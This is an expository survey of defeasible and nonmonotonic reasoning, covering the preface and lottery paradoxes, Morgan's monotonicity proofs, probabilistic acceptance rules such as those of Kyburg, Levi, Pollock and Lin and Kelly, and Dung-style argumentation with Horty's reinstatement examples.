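This one is harder to defend for people who know that they make mistakes. Suppose an author has checked every statement in her long book and believes each one, but knows that all her earlier books contained errors. Her statements together entail the long statement that joins them all with "and". She disbelieves that long statement even though she believes each part of it, and this seems more reasonable than either doubting statements she has carefully checked or declaring the book free of error. Harman argues more generally that a fallible person should believe that at least one of his or her beliefs is false, so a rational person's beliefs cannot all be true. He also thinks that ordinary people who meet a paradox they can't solve should often live with the contradiction and try to keep it isolated.

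The problem is acute for anyone who reasons by default, as Donald Perlis argues in *On the Consistency of Commonsense Reasoning*, building on an idea of Israel's. If a program has concluded by default that each bird it has heard about flies, remembers these conclusions, and also believes that some of them are mistaken, its beliefs are inconsistent. Perlis traces the trouble to the step from "tentatively, Tweety flies" to "Tweety flies", which he calls a jump. Veltman's logic leaves this step out. A program that never jumped could stay consistent, but it would have trouble acting. Perlis counts a statement as a belief if the reasoner is willing to use it in making plans. Someone who walks to where the car was parked, without checking the buses in case it has gone, therefore believes that it is there. He concludes that a theory of commonsense reasoning has to deal with inconsistent beliefs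 as a normal occurrence, whereas the standard default logics of the time broke down when beliefs were inconsistent.

One could instead defend the weaker principle that people have some reason, which other reasons may outweigh, to avoid beliefs that cannot all be true. Harman worries that this principle has no special connection to logic, since we also have reason to avoid beliefs that we know are physically, chemically or geologically incompatible. One might answer that a person who knows that some combination is physically impossible has beliefs about physics that are logically inconsistent with it, but Harman is not sure that this answer works.

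Evershed (2021), in *Another way logic might be normative*, argues that no principle starting from validity currently meets the challenge, but that principles starting from invalidity can. Any principle of the second kind must be restricted to allow defeasible reasoning. If we ought never to believe something on the basis of premises that do not entail it, we ought never to conclude that Tweety flies.

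Even the weakest of these principles fails when we replace "entail" with |∼. "Bird" |∼ "flies" holds in the table of robins and penguins, yet a person who knows that Tweety is a penguin rightly believes that it is a bird and disbelieves that it flies. A bridge principle for defeasible consequence must therefore also require that the premises include everything relevant the person believes. The strongest argument against nonmonotonic logic as a guide to belief is based on the need for this condition.

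### Morgan's proofs

Charles Morgan's *The Nature of Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2000) gives four proofs that no nonmonotonic consequence relation can express constraints that hold for all rational believers. The shortest proof uses only a few definitions.

Morgan represents a person's beliefs at one moment by an ordering of sets of sentences. Γ ≤ Δ means that the sentences in Γ, taken together, are no more acceptable to the person than the sentences in Δ taken together. The ordering need not come from numbers, and the person may be unable to compare some sets. Morgan assumes that it has three properties:

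- Reflexivity: Γ ≤ Γ.
- Transitivity: if Γ ≤ Δ and Δ ≤ Θ, then Γ ≤ Θ.
- The subset principle: if Δ contains every sentence in Γ, then Δ ≤ Γ.

He defends the subset principle by comparing theories to buildings. Just as a house with a garage is harder to build than the house alone, a theory that claims both A and B is harder to support than one that claims only A.

For Morgan, a logic is any set L of such orderings, namely those that count as rational, and we may choose L however we like. He then requires that Γ ⊢ A hold exactly when Γ ≤ {A} in every ordering in L. The requirement has two halves. Soundness is the half that leads from Γ ⊢ A to Γ ≤ {A}, and completeness is the half that leads back. The proof runs as follows:

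1. Suppose that Γ ⊢ A.
2. By soundness, Γ ≤ {A} in every ordering in L.
3. By the subset principle, Γ ∪ Δ ≤ Γ in every ordering in L, whatever further premises Δ contains.
4. By transitivity, Γ ∪ Δ ≤ {A} in every ordering in L.
5. By completeness, Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ A.

So the consequence relation is monotonic. If "Tweety flies" follows from "Tweety is a bird", it still follows after we add that Tweety is a penguin. The argument's steps are correct, so anyone who wants to keep a nonmonotonic logic must deny one of its assumptions.

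Gregory Wheeler (2008), in *Applied Logic without Psychologism*, denies the subset principle, using an example from physics. Balmer's formula fitted four wavelengths that Ångström had measured in the light from hydrogen, and it predicted others. As physicists confirmed more of these, the formula and the list of measurements together became more acceptable, although the list had grown. According to Wheeler, Morgan confuses being harder to satisfy with being harder to support.

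Morgan could reply that the measurements raised the credibility of the formula in light of them. They did not raise the chance that the formula and all the measurements are true, which cannot rise when we add a measurement to the list. If "acceptable" means "likely to be true", the subset principle holds.

On that reading, though, soundness is no longer a plausible condition on defeasible inference. Suppose we rank the acceptability of a set of sentences by how normal the most normal situation is in which they are all true. The table of robins and penguins then gives an ordering with all three of Morgan's properties. "Tweety is a penguin" is at level 1, since the most normal penguin in the table is the ordinary one. "Tweety flies" is at level 0 because of the robin, and "Tweety does not fly" is at level 1. The premise is therefore no more acceptable than either conclusion. If L contained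 only this ordering, Morgan's definition would let us infer from "Tweety is a penguin" both that Tweety flies and that it does not. His condition compares how acceptable the premises and the conclusion are separately, so it does not measure whether the premises support the conclusion.

Wheeler mentions an alternative in a footnote, with thanks to the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, which is to ask whether the premises are more acceptable together with A than with not-A. In the table, "bird" is more acceptable with flying (level 0) than with not flying (level 1), and "penguin" is more acceptable with not flying (level 1) than with flying (level 2). This relation is nonmonotonic, but the ordering behind it still obeys the subset principle. The assumption to reject is Morgan's version of soundness.

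Morgan's second proof answers this reply because it starts from degrees of belief in a conclusion given some premises. It adds the assumption that if a state of belief is rational, so is the state that results from supposing some further statement to be true. If every rational person found flying more credible than not flying, given that Tweety is a bird, then so would a rational person who had supposed that Tweety is a penguin, since by the assumption they are still rational. That person would favour flying for a bird that is a penguin, which sensible people do not. So not all rational states of belief support the inference from "bird" to "flies". Morgan thinks it would be bizarre to reject the assumption and hold that people become irrational by supposing something.

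A defender can accept the assumption and still deny that a defeasible inference has to apply to people who know, or are supposing, more than its premises. Morgan anticipates this and replies that giving up soundness means admitting that the logic is sometimes irrational. But the logic misleads people only if they apply it to part of what they know. Someone who includes everything relevant among the premises never concludes that the penguin flies. The proof does establish that no nonmonotonic relation can bind believers regardless of what else they believe, but Lehmann and Magidor had already conceded this in their reading of |∼.

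The other two proofs concern conditional sentences, and Tweety can illustrate the last one. Suppose that "flies" follows from "bird". Trivially, "flies" also follows from "bird", "flies" and "penguin". If we can always move a premise into the conclusion as the condition of an "if", then "if penguin, flies" follows from "bird" and "flies". By Cut, it follows from "bird" alone. If we can also move the condition back among the premises, then "flies" follows from "bird" and "penguin", which restores monotonicity. Morgan notes that researchers have had to give up having both moves. With preferred models, the move back fails. "If penguin, flies", in the sense of "not a penguin, or flies", is true of all the most normal birds simply because they fly, and this gives us no information about penguins.

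### Where the heuristics come in

Morgan does not think that defeasible reasoning is irrational. In his view people use ordinary deductive logic throughout, and new information changes the picture of the world to which they apply it. He illustrates this with a list of background hypotheses in order of preference:

1. Animals that are birds and penguins do not fly.
2. Animals that are birds fly.
3. Animals do not fly.

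The reasoner starts from the known facts, goes down the list, and adds each hypothesis that is consistent with the facts and the hypotheses already added. If the reasoner knows only that Tweety is an animal, it can add all three hypotheses and deduce that Tweety does not fly. If Tweety is also a bird, the reasoner must leave out the hypothesis that animals do not fly, and deduces that Tweety flies. If Tweety is a penguin as well, the reasoner must leave out the hypothesis about birds, and deduces that Tweety does not fly. Every conclusion follows deductively from the facts and the added hypotheses. David Poole had reached a similar view of default logic in 1988, describing default reasoning as a problem about how people use logic.

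In its general form, Morgan's account is very close to Shoham's. An inductive inference is good if its conclusion is true in all the models of the premises that the reasoner presupposes. Morgan also notes the similarity to Kraus and colleagues. He disagrees with them about the choice of models, which he thinks rests on empirical assumptions, such as that most birds fly. He regards the principles that guide this choice as heuristics, which we should test like any other generalization about the world.

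Wheeler rejects Harman's charge that it is a category mistake to model reasoning with a logic, because he thinks we apply logic in the same way as any other branch of mathematics. If we put two drops of water together and get one drop, we learn that addition is the wrong model for counting drops, not that arithmetic is wrong. Likewise, proving that many nonmonotonic logics obey the six rules of Kraus and colleagues does not show that people's defeasible arguments should obey them. On this view, a logic, whether monotonic or nonmonotonic, is not a set of instructions for reasoning. If people rightly ignore one of its rules in some case, that counts against applying the logic to that case.

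Morgan's proofs that no nonmonotonic relation binds all believers do not show that the principles of defeasible reasoning are heuristics. They rule out universal principles that depend only on premises and conclusion, but a principle may also depend on the rest of what a person believes. In Morgan's example, X should believe A if X believes the premises, believes that they make A more probable than not, and believes nothing further that would reverse the balance. Learning that Tweety is a penguin does not refute this principle, because the last condition no longer holds. Morgan allows that there may be general principles of this sort, but would place them in a theory of rationality instead of a logic.

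Morgan's principle is about what to believe, not truth in all models, but it covers every case of its form. A single person who met its conditions and still ought not to believe A would refute it. Prakken's step from "not deductively valid" to "heuristic" leaves out principles like this, which are not deductively valid but allow no exceptions.

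## When may a reasoner accept a conclusion that does not follow?

A lottery with three tickets may be a counterexample to Morgan's principle. Suppose someone knows only that exactly one ticket will win. Each ticket has two chances in three of losing, so by the principle this person should believe that ticket 1 will lose. The same reasoning applies to tickets 2 and 3. Once the person believes that ticket 1 will lose, the principle no longer applies to the other two, because each then has only an even chance of losing. But then which ticket the person believes will lose depends on which one they considered first.

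The philosopher Henry Kyburg published this puzzle, known as the lottery paradox, in 1961. Demanding a higher probability does not remove it. Whether it refutes a principle like Morgan's depends on what accepting a statement commits a person to.

### Between certainty and degrees of belief

In principle, a person could give each statement exactly the degree of belief that the evidence supports and never accept any statement outright. Kyburg (1997), in *Probabilistic Acceptance*, answers that "life is too short to calculate these degrees of belief", if they exist at all.

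Loui describes accepted statements as both infallible and corrigible. They are infallible because the reasoner uses them all equally as premises, without probabilities, for as long as they are accepted, and corrigible because the reasoner may later stop accepting them. Neither certainty nor high probability has both features. Someone who gives a statement a probability of 1 and updates in the standard way, by conditioning on new evidence, can never lower that probability, while someone who gives it 0.95 can lower it but must include the remaining 0.05 in every calculation. Someone who accepts the statement leaves out the 0.05 for now but is ready to put it back.

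Richard Braithwaite suggested in 1946 that accepting a statement means being prepared to act as if it were true. This is too strong, because for almost any statement there are conceivable, if bizarre, circumstances in which nobody would act on it. Kyburg therefore ties acceptance to a range of circumstances, such as planning a trip by public transport, within which the person treats the statement as true and not as something to bet on. How probable the statement has to be depends on what is at stake in that range. Someone who accepts that Tweety can fly puts a top on the cage. If a suspicious-looking stranger then offers two to one that Tweety can't fly, the offer itself is evidence that something is unusual, and the person may stop accepting the statement.

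Measurement gives a numerical example. In Kyburg (1989), *Evidential and Practical Certainty*, a reasoner keeps two sets of statements, the evidence and the "practical certainties" that the evidence makes probable enough. Suppose a method of measuring has a standard deviation of 0.05 cm, and we count a result as practically certain if it lies within three standard deviations. One reading of 23.40 cm lets us accept that the distance is between 23.25 and 23.55 cm. If a second reading gives 23.50 cm, the average is 23.45 cm and the margin shrinks to 0.15/√2 cm, so we now accept that the distance is between about 23.34 and 23.56 cm. We no longer accept that it is at most 23.55 cm, although neither reading was wrong. An engineer who has to bridge that distance takes the current interval for granted.

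### The lottery paradox

The simplest rule for moving a statement from probable to accepted is the high-probability rule. If K is the evidence and e is a small number, then

accept h if and only if Prob(h | K) > 1 − e.

Let e be 0.01, so that the threshold is 0.99, and take a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. The probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999, so we accept that it will lose. For the same reason, we accept that each of the other tickets will lose. We also accept that one ticket will win, since the rules guarantee it. These 1,001 statements cannot all be true. The same inconsistency arises with a threshold of 0.9999 and 20,000 tickets, and with any threshold below 1 if the lottery is large enough.

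The probability that k particular tickets all lose is 1 − k/1000. For nine tickets it is 0.991, which is above the threshold, but for ten it is exactly 0.990, which is not. For all thousand it is 0, so by the rule we accept that not all of them lose. The high-probability rule alone therefore never leads us to accept a contradiction. We reach one only if we may also join accepted statements with "and" and accept the result.

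This problem also arises outside gambling. Prakken, in *Rethinking the Rationality Postulates for Argumentation-Based Inference*, gives the example of a complex machine. We can rationally accept that any given part will not malfunction, while knowing that some part eventually will. Kyburg's own example is a series of a thousand measurements. If the errors are normally distributed, each measurement has a 99.7% chance of being within three standard deviations of the truth, but the chance that all of them are is about 7%.

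### Accepting each statement but not all of them

Kyburg keeps the high-probability rule and gives up the rule of conjunction. For each ticket, we accept that it will lose, but we do not accept that tickets 1 to 10 will all lose. We may still accept whatever follows from a single accepted statement, because it is at least as probable as that statement. If each of k statements has a probability of at least 1 − ε, the chance that at least one is false is at most kε, so their conjunction has a probability of at least 1 − kε. Anything we deduce from two premises that are each at least 0.99 probable is therefore at least 0.98 probable, and anything we deduce from ten such premises is at least 0.9 probable.

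Any hundred statements accepted at the threshold of 0.99 can be true together, because their conjunction has a probability above zero. We need a longer list to reach a contradiction in the lottery. We accept that the winner is not among tickets 1 to 9, since the probability of that is 0.991, and likewise for tickets 10 to 18 and so on. It takes 112 such statements to rule out every ticket.

A person who follows Kyburg has inconsistent beliefs, but the inconsistency does no damage if nobody is allowed to use all of them at once. In his 1989 paper, Kyburg concludes that an argument should persuade us only if it is valid and the conjunction of its premises is acceptable, not just each premise. Loui defends this by pointing out that we accepted the premises because they were probable, so it would be hypocritical to accept an improbable conclusion just because it follows from them.

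The obvious objection is that people combine their beliefs all the time, and Prakken thinks it too strong to call this always irrational. Kyburg's position is not quite that strong, since he allows any conjunction that is probable enough by itself. But Prakken wants a middle way, which he credits to Makinson (2012). *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* treats conjunction as a "lossy" rule that is safe for a few steps but becomes unreliable over many.

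Prakken works this out in an argumentation system. An argument that k tickets will all lose competes with an argument that one of them will win, which is built from the statements that the other tickets will lose. Prakken measures the weakness of an argument by the number of uncertain premises it uses, and lets one argument beat another outright only if the difference is large. With a million tickets and a required difference of 600,000, the argument that k tickets will all lose is justified if k is below 200,000, undecided if k is between 200,000 and 800,000, and defeated if k is above 800,000. The justified conjunctions in this example are those with a probability above 0.8, so the ordering of arguments acts as a probability threshold. He leaves open how to choose such orderings in a principled way for other subjects.

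In the revised system, a reasoner may always accept what follows deductively from accepted conclusions if at most one of them is uncertain. If two or more are uncertain, whether the reasoner may accept what follows depends on the case. Prakken's reason is that deduction preserves truth, which is different from rational acceptability. This applies his 2002 distinction to deduction itself.

### Keeping accepted statements consistent

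Other philosophers thought that accepted statements must be consistent and closed under deduction, and changed the rule to make them so.

Under Keith Lehrer's rule, we accept a statement only if it is more probable than each of its rivals, which are the other members of any minimally inconsistent set that contains it. A set is minimally inconsistent if its members cannot all be true but removing any one of them would make the rest consistent. In a thousand-ticket lottery, given that some ticket will win, the thousand statements "this ticket will lose" form such a set. They are all equally probable, so we accept none of them. This result depends on the tickets having equal chances, however. Kyburg considers a lottery in which each ticket has a slightly better chance than the one before. We accept that ticket 1 will lose, because that statement is more probable than any of its rivals. Once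 ticket 1 is ruled out, we accept that ticket 2 will lose for the same reason, and so on until we conclude that the last ticket will win, though its chance may be barely more than one in a thousand.

Jaakko Hintikka and Risto Hilpinen avoid the paradox by letting a person accept only universal generalizations on the basis of probability, and only after enough observations to ensure that no contradiction can arise. Otherwise, a person accepts only what follows deductively from the evidence and earlier accepted statements. Loui reports that critics mainly complained that the formal language was too restricted. The limit on acceptance is severe for defeasible reasoning. "Birds normally fly" is not a universal generalization and "Tweety flies" is about one bird, so a reasoner with only this acceptance rule could not conclude that Tweety flies, the usual first example in introductions to the subject.

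Isaac Levi treats acceptance as a decision in which we weigh the value of information against the risk of error. We start with a question and a list of possible answers. An answer hᵢ stays open if

Q(hᵢ) > q·M(hᵢ),

where Q(hᵢ) is its probability, M(hᵢ) measures how much information we would gain by ruling it out, and q says how much we care about information compared with avoiding error. We then accept that one of the open answers is correct.

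Suppose all the answers are equally informative, so that M is 1/n when there are n of them, and let q be 0.1. If we ask which of the thousand tickets will win, each answer has a probability of 0.001, which is above q·M, or 0.0001. Every answer stays open, and we accept only that some ticket will win. If we ask instead whether ticket 1 will win, there are two answers and q·M is 0.05. "Yes" has a probability of 0.001, which is below 0.05, so we rule it out and accept that ticket 1 will lose. What a person may accept therefore depends on the question. A person who asked about each ticket in turn would conclude that every ticket will lose, except that Levi also requires new conclusions to be consistent with what the person has already accepted.

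Reasoners can also keep the statements they accept consistent by considering them in order, and Choh Man Teng proposed judging each statement given those already accepted. Suppose we accept a statement only if its probability is above 0.99. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, we accept that ticket 1 will lose. That leaves 999 tickets, so ticket 2 has a probability of 998/999 of losing, and we accept that it will lose too. We stop when 100 tickets are left, because the next ticket's probability of losing is then exactly 0.99. We have now accepted that the winner is among the last hundred tickets, which had a probability of 0.1 at the start. If we had started from the other end, we would have accepted that it was among the first hundred.

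Kyburg recognizes this as the problem of multiple extensions, in which each order of reasoning produces its own extension. Picking one is as arbitrary as it was in the Nixon example, while accepting only what they all share leaves us with the rules of the lottery and no defeasible conclusion.

### Pollock's mutual defeat

In *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, Pollock (2001) holds that a high probability gives us a reason to believe a statement, but one that other arguments can defeat. If the probability that an F is a G is at least r, and r is more than 0.5, then learning that something is an F gives us a defeasible reason to believe that it is a G. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, we therefore have a strong reason to believe that ticket 1 will lose. But we have equally strong reasons to believe that each of the other 999 will lose, and since one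 ticket must win, together they support the conclusion that ticket 1 will win. The same holds for every ticket. No argument is stronger than the others, so we should accept none of the conclusions.

Pollock adds a complication that earlier theories, including his own from 1987, got wrong. Suppose we know about the lottery from a newspaper. If we could conclude that each ticket will lose, we could also conclude that no ticket will win, which would give us an argument that the newspaper's description is false. But we should not doubt a newspaper merely because it describes a large lottery.

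Pollock argued directly against accepting that a single ticket will lose. Suppose a lottery has a million tickets at one dollar each and a prize of a billion dollars. Anyone who believed that a particular ticket would lose, and not just that it was unlikely to win, would be irrational to buy it whatever the prize. But buying it is clearly sensible, so the belief cannot be justified.

This argument is too strong, because it would also show that nobody is justified in believing that Tweety flies. If someone offered to sell us a contract for a dollar that would pay a billion dollars if Tweety turned out to be unable to fly, we should buy it. Kyburg's notion of acceptance avoids this problem, because a person accepts a statement only for a certain range of circumstances, and this offer falls outside that range.

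Mutual defeat is a better reason for treating lotteries differently from birds. Pollock uses it to distinguish the lottery from the case of an author who believes every statement in her book but expects it to contain errors. If we learn that 999 tickets have lost, we know that the last one has won. But learning that 999 statements in the book are true does not make the remaining one more likely to be false. The statements therefore do not defeat each other, and Pollock concludes that the author is justified in believing each of them and in believing that they are all true.

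If the book contains 1,000 independent statements and each has a probability of 0.999, the probability that they are all true is about 0.37. Pollock answers that this figure applies to books of this general sort but not to this particular book, because the author has undefeated arguments for everything in it. He relies on what he calls the weakest link principle, that if no other arguments are relevant, a conclusion is as well supported as the weakest premise or step that leads to it. On that view, joining a thousand statements does not in itself reduce support, whereas for Kyburg every added statement does. The probabilities seem to support Kyburg here, since someone who would lose heavily from any error in the book would be foolish to rely on its having none. Kyburg also reports a finding by Scott Goodwin and Eric Neufeld that many real state and provincial lotteries raise the paradox even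 though their tickets are independent. If so, Pollock's way of distinguishing lotteries from books does not work.

### What "justified" adds to "accepted"

A person can accept a statement for bad reasons. Suppose that Ann knows the odds against her lottery ticket were a thousand to one, and on that basis accepts that it lost. Ben accepts that his football team lost after reading the result in a newspaper that gets one result in five hundred wrong. Ben is more likely to be wrong, yet most people would say that he is entitled to believe that his team lost, while Ann should say only that her ticket almost certainly did.

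If that is right, a high probability is not enough for justified belief. Kelp (2017) reaches the same conclusion with a different argument in *Lotteries and justification*. The usual lottery paradox arises from three claims: that we can justifiably believe whatever is highly probable, that we can join justified beliefs together, and that we can't justifiably believe a known contradiction. Kelp argues that we have to drop the claim about probability, because versions of the paradox arise without either of the others.

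Pollock's account fits the case of Ann and Ben well. A belief is justified if the argument for it is undefeated given the reasoning the person has done so far, though completing all the relevant reasoning might change their view. Ben's argument from the newspaper has no rival, while Ann's competes with arguments about all the other tickets. A justified conclusion has therefore survived the objections the reasoner knows about. A high probability measures how often we would be wrong to rely on conclusions like this one, and an objection can defeat an argument without changing that probability much.

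Prakken objects to the cautious alternative of letting Ann accept only that her ticket very probably lost. Many everyday defaults arguably rest on probabilities too, so if we must mention the probability for the lottery, it is hard to see why we may leave it out when we conclude that Tweety flies. The difference between Ann and Ben suggests an answer, but that answer depends on how many arguments are competing, not on the form of the inference.

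### Is an acceptance rule a logic?

Any acceptance rule produces a consequence relation. If a person updates their probabilities on A, applies the rule, and then accepts B, we write A |∼ B. This definition comes from the philosophers Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly. Mierzewski (2025), in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, uses it to ask which logic each acceptance rule generates. We can then compare that logic with the inference rules of Kraus and colleagues.

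The high-probability rule violates Cut. In the lottery with a threshold of 0.99, we accept that the winner is not among tickets 1 to 9. If we learned that this was true, 991 tickets would be left, and the probability that the winner was not among tickets 10 to 17 would be 983/991, or about 0.992. We would then accept that the winner was not among tickets 1 to 17. By Cut, we should accept this already, but its current probability is 0.983, which is below the threshold.

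The rule also violates cautious monotony, though only slightly. If p and q each have a probability above 0.99 and we learn that p is true, the probability of q can fall below the threshold, but it stays above 0.989. *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) notes that with any threshold above about 0.62, learning something we already believed never takes us from believing a statement to believing its negation.

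In 2007, James Hawthorne and David Makinson listed rules that do hold at every threshold. One, a weaker relative of cautious monotony, is that if we accept "B and C" given A, we still accept C given both A and B. This holds because supposing B to be true can only make C more probable than "B and C" was. Another is that if we would accept C on learning B, and also on learning not-B, we should accept C now, since its present probability lies between the other two. Adding conjunction to their list gives us back all six rules of Kraus and colleagues. For instance, if we accept B and accept C, conjunction gives us "B and C", and the weaker rule then lets us keep C when we learn B, which is cautious monotony. So Kyburg's reasoner does have a logic, and it is separated from the standard one by conjunction, the rule that leads to the lottery paradox.

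Lin and Kelly (2012) wanted to keep conjunction. In *A geo-logical solution to the lottery paradox, with applications to conditional logic*, they defend acceptance rules that avoid the paradox, allow all deductive consequences, and generate exactly Ernest Adams's logic of conditionals, which for simple defaults amounts to the same six rules. Their method, which Mierzewski traces to an idea of Levi's, compares odds. We rule out an answer if the most probable answer is, say, more than ten times as probable, and accept that one of the remaining answers is correct. In a fair lottery all the answers are equally probable, so we rule out none.

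The ordering of situations can come from their probabilities. One situation counts as more normal than another if it is more than ten times as probable. When new information rules out some situations, the odds between the others stay the same, and so does their ordering. Revising beliefs by the ordering therefore leads to the same beliefs as updating the probabilities and then applying the acceptance rule. Mierzewski reports Kelly and Lin's proof that no sensible acceptance rule can make the two methods agree for the most widely used theory of belief revision.

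This way of accepting conclusions violates rational monotony, which requires us to keep a conclusion when we learn something we had not ruled out. Suppose that a parcel will arrive on Monday with a probability of 60%, on Tuesday with 35%, and on Wednesday with 5%. Monday is twelve times as probable as Wednesday, which is enough for us to rule out Wednesday and accept that the parcel will come on Monday or Tuesday. Monday then passes without a parcel. We had not ruled that out, so by rational monotony we should go on ruling out Wednesday. But Tuesday is only seven times as probable as Wednesday, which is not enough to rule Wednesday out. Reconsidering Wednesday seems reasonable here, and Lin and Kelly prove more generally that rational monotony is not a suitable axiom for reasoning under uncertainty.

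The result is less welcome if Anna holds 200 of the thousand tickets and 800 other people hold one each. If we ask who will win, Anna is 200 times as likely as anyone else, so we rule out all the others and accept that she will win, although her probability of winning is only 0.2. If we ask only whether Anna will win, the odds are four to one against her, and we accept nothing. Lin and Kelly also prove that acceptance rules become trivial if they must give the same verdict under every question.

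Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory rules out accepting that Anna will win. A statement is stable if its probability stays above a threshold, say one half, whatever we learn that is consistent with it. We accept the strongest stable statement and everything that follows from it. In a fair lottery, "ticket 1 will lose" is not stable, because learning that the winner was either ticket 1 or ticket 2 would lower its probability to exactly one half. Mierzewski shows that the resulting logic keeps rational monotony but gives up reasoning by cases, and that no ordering of situations by normality can represent it.

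The rule about cases told us to expect a great party on hearing that John or Cathy would come. Suppose that exactly one of them will come, that each is equally likely, and that the party has a 60% chance of being great with either of them. If we know who is coming, we accept that the party will be great. If we don't, the chance is still 60%, but it is no longer stable. If we learned that the party would not be both great and attended by Cathy, the remaining possibilities would be a great party with John, which had a 30% chance, and a dull party with either guest, which had a 40% chance. The probability of a great party would then fall to three in seven.

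Stability also depends on what else the person is considering. Suppose Tweety flies with a probability of 0.95, and the person is also thinking about an unrelated lottery with a thousand tickets. The statement "Tweety cannot fly, or ticket 1 will win" is consistent with Tweety flying, but learning it would cut the probability that Tweety flies to about 0.02. So a person who accepts that Tweety flies has to give up that conclusion once they start thinking about the lottery tickets.

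Each of these rules is exact, and each has a case in which it leads to a conclusion that looks wrong. Philosophers in this literature count such cases against a rule, much as Horty would. According to Loui, though, Levi doubted that intuition would ever settle which properties acceptance should have, and suggested looking at what people want accepted statements for. The statements should be consistent if we mean to update probabilities on them, but requiring consistency would distort a record of what somebody actually believes.

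## Does a defeated argument recover when its attacker is defeated?

Horty's criticism began with reinstatement, in which a defeated argument recovers because a third argument defeats its attacker. People reason this way in ordinary debate when they answer an objection and return to their earlier view. Horty argued in 2001 that reinstatement sometimes commits a reasoner to a conclusion that nobody should draw from the premises.

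### Acceptability

The standard account of reinstatement comes from the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, whose *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995) set out to make precise an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". In Dung's example, A and B, whose countries are at war, argue about who is blocking negotiations. A blames B's government for not recognizing A's. B replies that the lack of recognition is mutual, so neither side can blame the other without accepting blame itself. A then adds that B's government is a terrorist government, which would justify not recognizing it. If the exchange stops there, A has won.

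Dung's theory leaves out what the arguments are about and keeps only a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. Its central definition is this:

*An argument A is acceptable with respect to a set S of arguments if, for every argument B that attacks A, some argument in S attacks B.*

Let F(S) be the set of arguments that are acceptable with respect to S. A skeptical reasoner starts with the empty set and applies F repeatedly until nothing changes. Dung calls the final set the grounded extension. In the quarrel, let i₁ and i₂ be the first speaker's arguments and a the reply. i₁ and a attack each other, and i₂ attacks a. Only i₂ has no attacker, so F(∅) = {i₂}. The only attacker of i₁ is a, and i₂ attacks a, so F({i₂}) = {i₁, i₂}. Applying F again adds nothing, so {i₁, i₂} is the grounded extension. The return of i₁ at the second step is reinstatement.

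In the Nixon example the only two arguments attack each other, so F(∅) is empty and the skeptical reasoner accepts neither. Dung also defines stable extensions, which correspond to Reiter's extensions. A set of arguments is a stable extension if no member attacks another and its members between them attack every argument outside it. The Nixon example has two stable extensions, each containing one of the arguments.

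Dung proved that most of the major nonmonotonic logics, including Reiter's default logic and Pollock's 1987 theory, are special cases of this theory. But Dung did not think anyone could prove the theory itself correct, and held that only relevant and convincing examples could support it. A convincing counterexample therefore matters a good deal.

### Direct and indirect reinstatement

Prakken applies the same definition with defeat in place of attack, so an argument has no effect on a conflicting argument with higher priority. He also distinguishes two forms of reinstatement, because Horty rejects only one of them.

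Suppose we conclude that Tweety flies because it is a bird. Someone then reports seeing that Tweety is a penguin, which by default implies that it does not fly. We later learn that the sighting took place during a blizzard and is therefore unreliable, so our original conclusion is reinstated. Prakken calls this reinstatement indirect because the blizzard counts against the intermediate step "Tweety is a penguin" rather than the conclusion "Tweety does not fly". Nobody objects to the recovery here, because without the sighting we again know only that Tweety is a bird.

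Reinstatement is direct when the arguments conflict over their final conclusions. Suppose that Tweety is a magic penguin, and that magic penguins normally fly. Argument A is that Tweety is a bird, so it flies. Argument B is that Tweety is a penguin, so it does not fly. Argument C is that Tweety is a magic penguin, so it flies.

The more specific default takes priority, so C defeats B and B defeats A. C has no defeater, so it enters the grounded extension first, and A follows because C defeats B. The reasoner then has two justified arguments that Tweety flies, one based on its being a magic penguin and the other on its being a bird. Horty objects that Tweety flies because it is a magic penguin, not because it is a bird. In the blizzard example we stopped believing that Tweety was a penguin, but here we still believe it, and the general rule about birds is a poor guide to penguins.

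One might shrug this off, since "Tweety flies" is the right conclusion and the surplus argument seems harmless. Horty considered that response and, as Prakken retells it, rejected it with an example in which the surplus argument changes the conclusion. It has three defaults:

- Microsoft employees tend to be millionaires.
- New Microsoft employees tend to have less than half a million dollars.
- New Microsoft employees in department X tend to have at least half a million.

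(The first had some currency when Horty wrote. *Argument construction and reinstatement in logics for defeasible reasoning* lists among its references a *Newsweek* article of December 1997 headed "Millionaires next door".)

Jeff is a new employee in department X of Microsoft. Argument A is that he works for Microsoft and so has at least a million dollars. Argument B is that he is new and so has less than half a million. Argument C is that he is new and in department X and so has at least half a million. By specificity, C takes priority over B, and B over A. A and C do not conflict, because anyone with a million dollars has at least half a million. So C enters the grounded extension at the first step and A at the second, as with the magic penguin, and the reasoner concludes that Jeff is a millionaire.

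A made-up example shows the problem with that. Suppose the company has 1,000 employees. The 800 who are not new are all millionaires. Of the 200 new ones, 180 have less than half a million dollars, and the other 20, who make up department X, have $600,000 each. Then 80% of all employees are millionaires, 90% of the new ones have less than half a million, and everyone in department X has at least half a million. All three defaults hold, but nobody in department X is a millionaire. With other figures, everyone in the department might be. From the defaults we can conclude only that Jeff probably has at least half a million.

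### Switching a default off

Prakken agrees that the conclusion about Jeff is wrong, and accepts the criticism of the system that he and Sartor published in 1997. He denies that reinstatement is the cause. The cause, in his view, is that the three defaults leave something out, namely that information about new employees makes the company-wide default inapplicable to them. Logicians can write this with exception clauses, and the system of 1997 already allowed them, though Prakken and Sartor did not use them in most of their examples. With the clauses, the theory looks like this, where ∧ is "and", and Ab₁ is short for "abnormal with respect to r₁":

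- r₁: Microsoft employee ∧ ¬Ab₁ → at least $1 million
- r₂: new employee → Microsoft employee
- r₃: new employee ∧ ¬Ab₃ → less than $½ million
- r₄: new employee → Ab₁
- r₅: new employee in X → new employee
- r₆: new employee in X ∧ ¬Ab₆ → at least $½ million
- r₇: new employee in X → Ab₃

These rules have no exceptions beyond those stated in their clauses. The reasoning is defeasible because we consider only the models with as few abnormalities as possible, so we assume that Jeff is normal in every respect in which the rules do not make him abnormal.

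| What we know about Jeff | Abnormalities that follow | What we conclude |
|---|---|---|
| He works for Microsoft | none | at least $1 million |
| He is a new employee | Ab₁ | less than $½ million |
| He is a new employee in X | Ab₁ and Ab₃ | at least $½ million |

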